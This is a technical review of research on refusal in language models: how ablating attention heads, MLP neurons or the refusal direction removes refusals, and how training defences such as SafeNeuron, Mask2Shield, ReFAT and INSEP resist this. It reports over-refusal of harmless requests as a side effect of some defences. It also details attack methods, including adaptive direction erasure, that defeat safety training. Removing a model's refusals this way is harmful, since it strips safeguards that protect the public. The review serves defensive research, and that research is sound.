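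Huang and colleagues, who ended many refusals by removing dozens of top-ranked heads, also trained the same four models to withstand such removals. They used 256 harmful requests, paired with each model's own replies. On these requests, they switched off each head with a probability of one half and doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total unchanged. They left every head on for harmless requests.

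They then computed a new refusal direction for each trained model, ranked its heads again and removed up to 200 of them. The share of harmful answers rose much more gradually than in the original models, though they report this only as curves. Other abilities declined little, and the largest drop across seven benchmarks was 2.5 points, on science questions in Llama-2. The refusal rate on harmless requests changed by at most 2.4 points.

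Huang and colleagues don't report a model trained on the same data without dropping heads, so extra refusal training could explain some of the improvement. They also scored replies with a harm classifier, which is unreliable when about 200 heads are removed because the models become incoherent.

The flatter curve also doesn't show that the remaining heads compensate actively, by increasing their output when others are removed. Suppose refusal needs 2 units of signal, and three heads supply 2 units each. Removing all three leaves nothing. If training spreads the same 6 units evenly over 60 heads, removing any three leaves 5.7, and the model still refuses. This would be passive compensation, because no head has to increase its output. To detect active compensation, researchers would have to measure the remaining heads' output before and after the removal.

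### Freezing neurons and masking them

SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to MLP neurons. It identifies the neurons most associated with safety and freezes them during further training, so that only other parts of the model can change. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare SafeNeuron's published results with those of their own method, which sets the safety neurons to zero while the model trains on refusals.

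The test searches each trained model for safety neurons again, then sets the ones it finds to zero. The table shows average results for nine models, each given 313 harmful requests. Preference training rewards a model for favouring refusals over harmful answers.

| Further training | Average harmful answers after the removal | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 210–279 |
| Strengthening the safety neurons | 234 | 166–273 |
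| Preference training alone | 147 | 22–255 |
| Preference training with safety neurons frozen (SafeNeuron) | 90 | 20–183 |
| Refusal training with safety neurons masked (Mask2Shield) | 14 | 1–44 |

Ordinary preference training accounts for about two thirds of SafeNeuron's improvement. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, freezing the neurons added almost nothing to that improvement. The averages exclude a tenth model, which still answered 257 requests after SafeNeuron training, even with no neurons removed.

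Freezing may work less well than masking because frozen neurons remain active. The model can still refuse through them, so training does little to build refusal into other parts. But the two methods also used different training data, so the controls that Ying and colleagues ran on three of the models are better evidence of masking's effect. After the removal, models trained with the safety neurons masked gave only 2 to 7 harmful answers, compared with 120 to 225 after the same training without a mask and 103 to 217 when random neurons were masked.

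These controls are strong evidence that the original models could have had more protection against losing these neurons. They don't show whether refusal was localized in the neurons or only passed through them, because refusal has no backup in either case.

Masking can also make a model refuse too much. Ying and colleagues trained their models to keep giving their original answers to harmless requests. This step reduced the number of replies containing refusal phrases, out of 100 arithmetic problems, from between 27 and 73, depending on the model, to zero. The clearest remaining side effect was a drop in Gemma-7B's arithmetic score from 33.2% to 26.5%. The researchers did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, where unnecessary refusals are more likely.

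One experiment removed progressively larger groups of neurons from a trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most associated with safety. Removing 2% led to 11 harmful answers. Removing 5% led to 18, but nearly a third of the replies no longer made sense, and at 10% no replies did. Removing neurons therefore broke the model before it ended most refusals. The experiment did not repeat the series on the original model, so it does not show how far training moved the breaking point.

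### Removing the safety neurons gradually

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, froze the safety neurons and removed them in stages during preference training, starting with the most important. By the end, the model was training without any of the neurons they had originally identified. They then restored those neurons and searched the finished model again, removing 1% of its neurons in each round.

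The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how much harmful help a model gives. For neuron removal, each reported score is the average, across requests, of each request's highest score from any round.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds | Trained, 5 rounds | Trained, 15 rounds | Original, direction erased | Trained, direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
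| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Again, part of the gain came from the extra training. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons removed lowered the five-round score from 0.71 to 0.52, and training with random neurons removed lowered it to 0.50. Removing the safety neurons all at once lowered it to 0.38, while removing them gradually lowered it to 0.23.

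The results for erasing the refusal direction are more surprising, because the training removed only neurons. If other neurons had learned to write along the same direction, erasing it would have cancelled their output too, as in the ten-writer circuit. The trained models therefore probably carry some of the refusal signal outside the direction found by averaging.

Other abilities changed little, except that TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points. Erasing the refusal direction tends to lower those scores instead. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not measure how widely refusal is spread in the trained models.

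The search method also limits what these studies can find. All three neuron methods search the MLP layers, but *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that most safety neurons are in the attention layers. The important neurons can also change as the weights do, so *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search during training.

### The missing joint removals

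All these tests remove many components together, but that is not the same as a double knockout. Training might add a backup, so that the original safety neurons and a new set are each enough to produce refusal. Removing either set would then leave the model refusing, and removing both would end refusal. Alternatively, training might only move refusal from the original neurons to the new set. Removing the original neurons would again leave the model refusing, but removing the new set alone would end refusal.

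Neither Dashtbani and Dmitrienko nor Ying and colleagues report testing the same trained model with the original set removed, with the new set removed, and with both removed. Ying and colleagues also did not test their finished models with the training mask switched back on. The fresh searches make it unlikely that refusal has moved to another small, easily found set, since removing that set should have ended refusal. They don't show whether the original neurons still contribute to refusal, or whether other neurons would change their activity if the original ones were removed.

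A joint test could also combine methods, such as erasing the refusal direction and removing the safety neurons. Each did limited damage on its own to the models in *Addition by Subtraction*. If doing both ended refusal, the two methods would probably be affecting parts that compensate for each other.

### Training against erasure of the refusal direction

Some methods erase the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which recalculates the direction every few steps. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) applied a similar method, DeepRefusal, and tested the trained models by erasing the direction again. Under erasure, the rate of harmful answers was 0.2% or less in two of the models but 36.9% in another.

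This protection can make a model refuse many harmless requests. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained Llama 3 8B with DeepRefusal, the model refused 48% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 5% for the original. Some of the trained model's robustness may therefore come from a stronger general tendency to refuse.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of refusals by training three models to answer harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then calculated a new refusal direction for each trained model and erased that direction.

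| Model | Refusal after erasure, original | Refusal after erasure, trained | Coherent replies after erasure, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

Harmful and harmless requests also remained further apart in the trained models' activity after erasure. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, erasure reduced the distance between the two group averages by 38% in the original model but only 13% in the trained version. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as evidence that training spread the refusal signal over several dimensions.

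This may be right, but their refusal score measures whether a judge model considered the reply safe, so a trained model that gave only the neutral overview and never refused could still pass. A model that begins with an overview also doesn't need to express refusal in its first words, so the refusal signal may have moved later in the text, and a direction measured at the end of the request might miss it. They erased only one direction at a time, and did not train a comparison model on short refusals to the same requests.

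In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested a method that disturbs a model's residual stream during training. They expected it to spread out refusal in Llama-2 7B, but they found no such protection. After they erased each model's own refusal direction, the trained version refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the trained model may not be worse, but it showed no improvement.

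The trained model's refusal signal had become more concentrated. Two dimensions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The trained model withstood erasure of the original's refusal direction better than erasure of its own. Erasing the trained model's direction from the original suppressed refusal even more effectively than erasing the original's own direction. The most effective direction still came from the same layer. These results suggest that training reshaped the old pathway instead of creating a second one. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether erasing both dimensions together would end the remaining refusals.

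A broader comparison also casts doubt on some of these protections. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained eight models with several published methods and tested them on the same requests. The table gives harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B. ART, like ReFAT, trains a model to refuse after a direction has been erased. For the last column, the researchers used a tool that adapts the layer, strength and number of directions to the model.

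| Training | One averaged direction erased | Erasure adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 |

ART protected well against removing one averaged direction but much less against the adapted erasure, possibly because its training had moved refusal to directions that a more flexible method could find. ReFAT barely helped here, although its default settings may not have suited this model.

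INSEP trains a model to make harmful and harmless requests look similar along the averaged direction while keeping its refusals. Refusal must then depend on something the average doesn't capture, but this could be a single mechanism with no backup. A direction trained specifically to stop the finished model from refusing might reveal such a mechanism, but Brugere and colleagues did not test one. They did check for broken models, and found that one version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of only 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

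### Why ordinary training might leave few backups

These experiments show that some models could have had more protection than they did, but not why ordinary safety training failed to provide it. One possible explanation is that training stops pushing once the model refuses reliably. Let $s$ be the total refusal signal, and suppose the probability of refusing is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. If training maximises $\log p$, its push towards a stronger signal is

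$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p .$$

At $s=5$, the model refuses 99.3% of the time and the push is only 0.007. If masking the main route lowers $s$ to −1, the probability of refusal falls to 27% and the push rises to 0.73, about 109 times as strong. The model's other parts then receive a much stronger training signal.

This is conjecture, but it fits the controls. Masking random neurons mostly leaves the main route working, so it should do little to build a backup route. Switching off half the heads is more disruptive, which may be why Huang and colleagues could choose the heads at random. Dashtbani and Dmitrienke give a similar reason for removing the most important neurons first.

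Abu Shairah and colleagues propose that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal because nearly all of them begin the same way. Another possible explanation is that the base model already recognises harmful requests, so safety training may need only one pathway to connect that recognition to a stock refusal.

Refusal could still acquire some backup protection incidentally, even under weak pressure. Simulated gene networks became tolerant of mutations without direct selection for tolerance, and self-repair appears in language models trained without dropout.

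## Experiments that separate the three readings

A few more experiments on the same model can separate localization, missing backup and masking, which a single removal cannot distinguish. The three toy circuits show which experiments help. As before, the model refuses if the total signal exceeds 1. In the missing-backup circuit, B is the fraud detector, which acts through A.

The table gives the results for a fraud request. To restore a component, the experimenter starts with a harmless request, on which every component is inactive, and sets that one component to its value on the fraud request.

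| Experiment | Masking | Localization | Missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0.90, complies | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| Remove B | 1.25, refuses | 1.70, refuses | 0, complies |
| Remove B and C | 0.80, complies | 1.70, refuses | 0, complies |
| Restore A alone | 0.80, complies | 1.70, refuses | 1.70, refuses |
| Restore B alone | 0.45, complies | 0, complies | 1.70, refuses |
| Halve A's output | 1.30, refuses | 0.85, complies | 0.85, complies |
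| Force A to −5 | −4.10, complies | −5, complies | −5, complies |

Removing A and forcing A both end refusal in every circuit, so neither test distinguishes the circuits. Removing B and C together and then restoring A alone does. Under masking, the model complies after both steps. Under localization, it refuses after both. Under missing backup, it complies after the joint removal and refuses after the restoration.

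Real experiments are harder because nobody knows in advance which components are B and C, and a real model may mix these arrangements.

### Removing components together or in sequence

A joint removal takes out two components at once, while a conditional removal takes out one component when another is already missing, the method Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads. In the masking circuit, removing B ends refusal only if C is already missing, whereas in the missing-backup circuit, removing B has the same effect whether or not C is present.

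The first removal should leave most refusals in place. The toy model complies once A is removed, so the refusal count can't fall further and removing B as well appears to do nothing. Erasing the refusal direction is a poor first step for the same reason, unless the experimenter also uses a continuous score.

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, removed rows of MLP weights, each of which sets one entry of a layer's output. In DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, removing one row raised the prediction loss by 0.02 and removing another raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.04, so testing the rows only one at a time would have made both look unimportant.

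They found the reverse in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Removing one row raised the loss by 287% and removing a second raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Removing the first row evidently does little damage if the second is also missing. A coding error could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values. They don't know the mechanism.

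Something similar could happen with refusal. If removing one head ended refusal and removing a second brought it back, the first head would not be necessary for refusal. The loss of refusal would come from what the second head does when the first is missing. None of the three readings describes this case, and a single removal can't detect it.

### Restoring one part

Restoration starts from a run without the behaviour and returns one part to its usual value. If the behaviour comes back, that part is enough to produce it in that setting.

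Removal and restoration can rank the same components very differently. In the GPT-2 name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the model on sentences with unrelated names and gave one head its output from the original sentence. Restoring the strongest name mover head this way raised the margin by 2.58, but removing it from the intact model lowered the margin by only 0.29. For heads that detect repeated names, removal had the larger effect. Restoring one of them did almost nothing, because it works through other heads that were still processing the wrong sentence.

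A large gain from restoring a component and a small loss from removing it therefore suggest that a backup exists. A small gain and a large loss suggest that the component depends on others. Neither pattern identifies the other components involved.

Kwon tested restoration on refusal itself by suppressing refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, without removing any component, and then adding vectors to the residual stream while the model wrote its reply. One vector was the average difference between the model's state when it was refusing and when it was not. Another was a harm direction.

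| What Kwon put back | Harmful requests refused | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing state | 74% | 0% with a random vector |
| Refusing state, in Phi-3-mini | 69% | 2% with a random vector |
| Harm direction | 48% | 14% with random directions |
| Harm direction, separate training and test requests | 42% | 13% with random directions |
| Whole average vector from harmful requests | 100% | 100% with the average from harmless requests |

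The control weakens the last row's result, which would otherwise be the most impressive. The average vector from harmless requests worked just as well, so replacing the whole vector must have restored refusal by disrupting the run, not by supplying information about harm.

The refusing state passed stricter checks. Kwon calculated it from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, and the random vector had the same length as the state. The refusing state was also fairly selective, raising refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

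The harm direction's smaller effect suggests that recognising harm is only part of what produces a refusal. The comparison doesn't show that refusal needs several directions, because the average vector added in the experiment is also a single direction. Kwon nonetheless describes the refusing state as multidimensional, in contrast to the single harm direction.

A failed restoration may mean only that the harm direction was added too weakly or at the wrong tokens. Halving the direction's strength reduced its effect from about 41% to 0%. Adding it at every token, including those of the request, restored 58% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, compared with 12% when Kwon added it only during the reply.

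These experiments don't separate the three readings, because the refusing state combines the output of many components and the experiments removed none of them. A component-level version would remove a group of heads and then restore them one at a time.

Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a restoration of this kind in GENERator, another DNA model. Removing one row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Restoring the row's output at only the first token brought the loss back to 6.386, while restoring it at a different token left the loss at 8.754. Nearly all of the row's effect comes from the first token. The same test would suit the silent refusal features in Llama, most of which switched on at the first token. If removing the features everywhere except the first token brought back the lost refusals, that would show that the refusals depend on the features' activity at that token.

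### Placing removal and forcing on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues treat every ablation as a dose. Their method compares a component's values on two matched inputs. For refusal, these could be a harmful request, on which the component's value is $a$, and a similar harmless one, on which it is $b$. Setting the component to $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2v-(a+b)}{a-b}.$$

The dose is +1 at the harmful value, −1 at the harmless value and 0 halfway between them. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on the harmful request and 1 on the harmless one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of about −1.7, so even zero ablation pushes this neuron past its harmless value. Forcing it to −20 gives a dose of −15.

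If refusal ends between +1 and −1, the neuron affects refusal within its normal range of activity, at least on those requests. If refusal ends only far below −1, the experimenter has probably overpowered other components, as in the single-neuron forcing experiments.

With zero, mean and resample ablation, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose, and it varies between inputs. When $a$ and $b$ are close together, even a small change in $v$ is a large dose. An average over many requests may therefore mix mild removals with strong forcing.

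Graded doses can also show how other components respond. In the four models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues changed the one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's signal, then measured the contributions of 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at other doses between +1 and −1. If a component were a backup that switched on only after a serious loss, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so results from strong forcing are poor predictors of the effect of removal.

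### Controls and repetition

One random control is not enough. Kwon's 24 random directions restored 14% of refusals on average, but individual directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60%, so a single draw could have made the harm direction look highly specific or worse than chance.

Random controls should also match the size of the real intervention. The random rows that Tzanakakis and colleagues first used were only 3% to 8% as large as the rows they were studying. They then compared each studied row with the five largest other rows in the same layer, and the studied row still did more damage than the typical large row in 19 of 22 models.

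An experimenter who removes B and C together to show that B covers for the loss of C should also run two controls. One removes C along with a random component matched to B, and the other removes B along with a random component matched to C. Without these controls, the extra damage could come from removing any two components of that size.

Repeating the experiment in other models shows how far a result extends. When Herring and colleagues zeroed 0.1% of the MLP neurons in eight models, refusal fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B, from the same family. In *Perturbation Probing*, ablating the selected neurons lowered the refusal score by 61% in a Qwen model and by 0% in a Gemma model. The models may have different circuits, and the same selection method may work better in some of them than in others, so differences this large don't necessarily mean that one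 of the experiments failed.

### When additive effects look like backup

Even a well-controlled joint removal can mislead if the experimenter scores refusal on an unsuitable scale. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 when $p = 0.5$ and have no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 4, and each of two removals subtracts 2.5 whether or not the other has happened.

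| Components removed | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal | Drop from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 98% | – |
| Either one | 1.5 | 82% | 16 points |
| Both | −1 | 27% | 71 points |

The joint drop of 71 points is more than twice the sum of the separate drops, which is 33 points before rounding. This looks like backup, even though the effects are exactly additive in log-odds. It still looks like backup if the separate effects are multiplied, as yeast geneticists do. With the intact model's refusal rate set to 1, the joint knockout's rate is about 0.27 and the product of the separate rates is about 0.69, so the interaction is about −0.42. This happens to equal the average score for duplicate genes from yeast's whole-genome duplication.

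Stronger removals create the opposite illusion. If each one subtracts 7, the chance of refusal falls to 5% after either removal and to almost 0% after both. Either removal alone lowers the chance by 93 points and both together lower it by 98, so the components now look like links in a chain.

Whether the first example counts as redundancy depends on what the experimenter is asking. The compensation is passive, as it is with B and C in the masking circuit. The model has more signal than it needs, but neither component behaves differently when the other is missing. To find out whether components respond to each other's loss, the experimenter needs a scale on which independent effects add up.

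### Global epistasis

Geneticists face the same problem when mutations have additive effects on a hidden trait, such as how tightly a protein binds, but the quantity they measure depends on that trait nonlinearly. They call the resulting interactions global, or nonspecific, epistasis. In specific epistasis, particular mutations interact in their effects on the trait itself. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* lists several sources of nonspecific epistasis, including measurements with a limited range and cutoffs for classifying a protein as functional. A refusal count also has a limited range and relies on a classification cutoff.

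Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a curve that levelled off. Analysing the results without accounting for the curve produced spurious interactions among as many as four mutations.

They then reanalysed seven experimental datasets, each covering every combination of five or six genetic changes. Five of them had a curved scale. In one of these five, on bacteria with variants of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, two large pairwise interactions almost disappeared after the correction, and 6 of the 27 interaction terms changed sign. The original study had used those two interactions to explain which evolutionary paths the enzyme could take.

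After the correction, all seven datasets still had significant interactions among four or more changes, and interactions among three or more explained 12.7% of the variation on average. Possible curvature is therefore a good reason to check an apparent interaction, but it isn't enough to dismiss one.

In proteins, a simple S-shaped curve often accounts for much of the apparent interaction between mutations. In the datasets that *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* examines, adding such a curve to a model without interactions raised the median share of variation the model predicted from 59% to 92%. The improvement was greatest where many variants sat at the upper or lower limit of the measurement. Refusal rates near 100% or 0% pose the same problem.

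### Choosing a scale for refusal

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that researchers can always describe a global curve as a set of specific interactions, or the reverse. They therefore need a reason beyond the mathematics to choose between the two descriptions.

Sailer and Harms recommend plotting each measured result against the result expected from adding the separate effects. If the points all follow a smooth bend, that suggests a problem of scale, while scatter around the bend suggests specific interactions. They advise fitting the simplest curve that captures the bend, because a sufficiently flexible curve would also absorb real interactions. *MoCHI*, a program for analysing mutation data, instead estimates the curve and the interactions together.

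An experimenter could do the same with refusal by removing many combinations of components, fitting the curve to some and testing it on the rest. Tzanakakis and colleagues did part of this for ten rows in DNABERT-2. On combinations they had not used for fitting, a model with pairwise interactions explained 79% of the variation in damage, compared with 58% for an additive model. They didn't try an additive model with a curve, so part of that gain may reflect a global curve rather than interactions between specific pairs. But the pair that did so much damage together also had the largest of the 45 fitted interactions, which suggests its interaction is specific to that pair.

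Log-odds are a sensible starting scale for a single request. The experimenter can estimate them by sampling many replies, or use the difference between the logits of refusing and agreeing words as a substitute that takes less compute. In *Perturbation Probing*, the sign of that difference matched the actual reply on 94% to 100% of harmful requests in three model families. The choice of words matters, however, because switching to a different refusal word changed about 70% of the top 50 neurons. The experimenter also needs to recheck the match after an ablation, because the model may then refuse in different words.

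Log-odds can mislead when the experimenter pools different requests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a test set, and removing either of two detectors lowers this to 82%. If one detector handles fraud and the other handles weapons, removing both should lower refusal to 66%, because each removal affects different requests. Adding the effects in log-odds would predict about 30%, so the detectors would appear to interact when they don't. Percentage points are the better scale here. Recording which requests change after each removal shows whether the two removals affect the same ones.

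Two patterns are evidence of a real interaction between components, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the results can produce them from additive effects. In the first, removing a component has no effect unless another component is also missing, as with a fully dormant backup. In the second, removing a component lowers refusal when another component is present and raises it when that component is absent. Establishing the first pattern also requires a score sensitive enough to show that the removal had no effect, and a refusal rate stuck at 100% is not.

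### What researchers have tried on refusal

No published study seems to have applied a full joint or conditional removal design to refusal. Such a study would remove the same components separately and together, count actual refusals, and include a matched control for each removal. Several studies have used parts of this design.

*Perturbation Probing* tested 105 neuron pairs and found almost additive effects, but the researchers scored the effects by logits, not by refusals. They also caution that the test can't rule out interactions in a widely distributed circuit, where each neuron's individual effect is too small to measure. The silent-feature experiment counted answered requests after separate and combined removals, but it had no random control for the features that switched on.

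*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* describes a leave-one-out test in four models. The researchers started with a set of components through which an added vector suppressed refusal, then left each one out of the intervention in turn. Because the model kept all of its components throughout, the test shows which ones the intervention needs to suppress refusal, but not which ones the model needs to refuse.

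*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses repeated conditional removal during training. In each round, the method erases all the refusal directions found so far, which encourages the model to develop a new one. Because the weights change between rounds, the results show what a model can learn but don't show which backups it already had.

A conditional test on attention heads would repeat Kwon's 336 single-head removals in a model that already lacked a chosen group of heads. This would take about as many runs as the original experiment, plus more for the matched controls.
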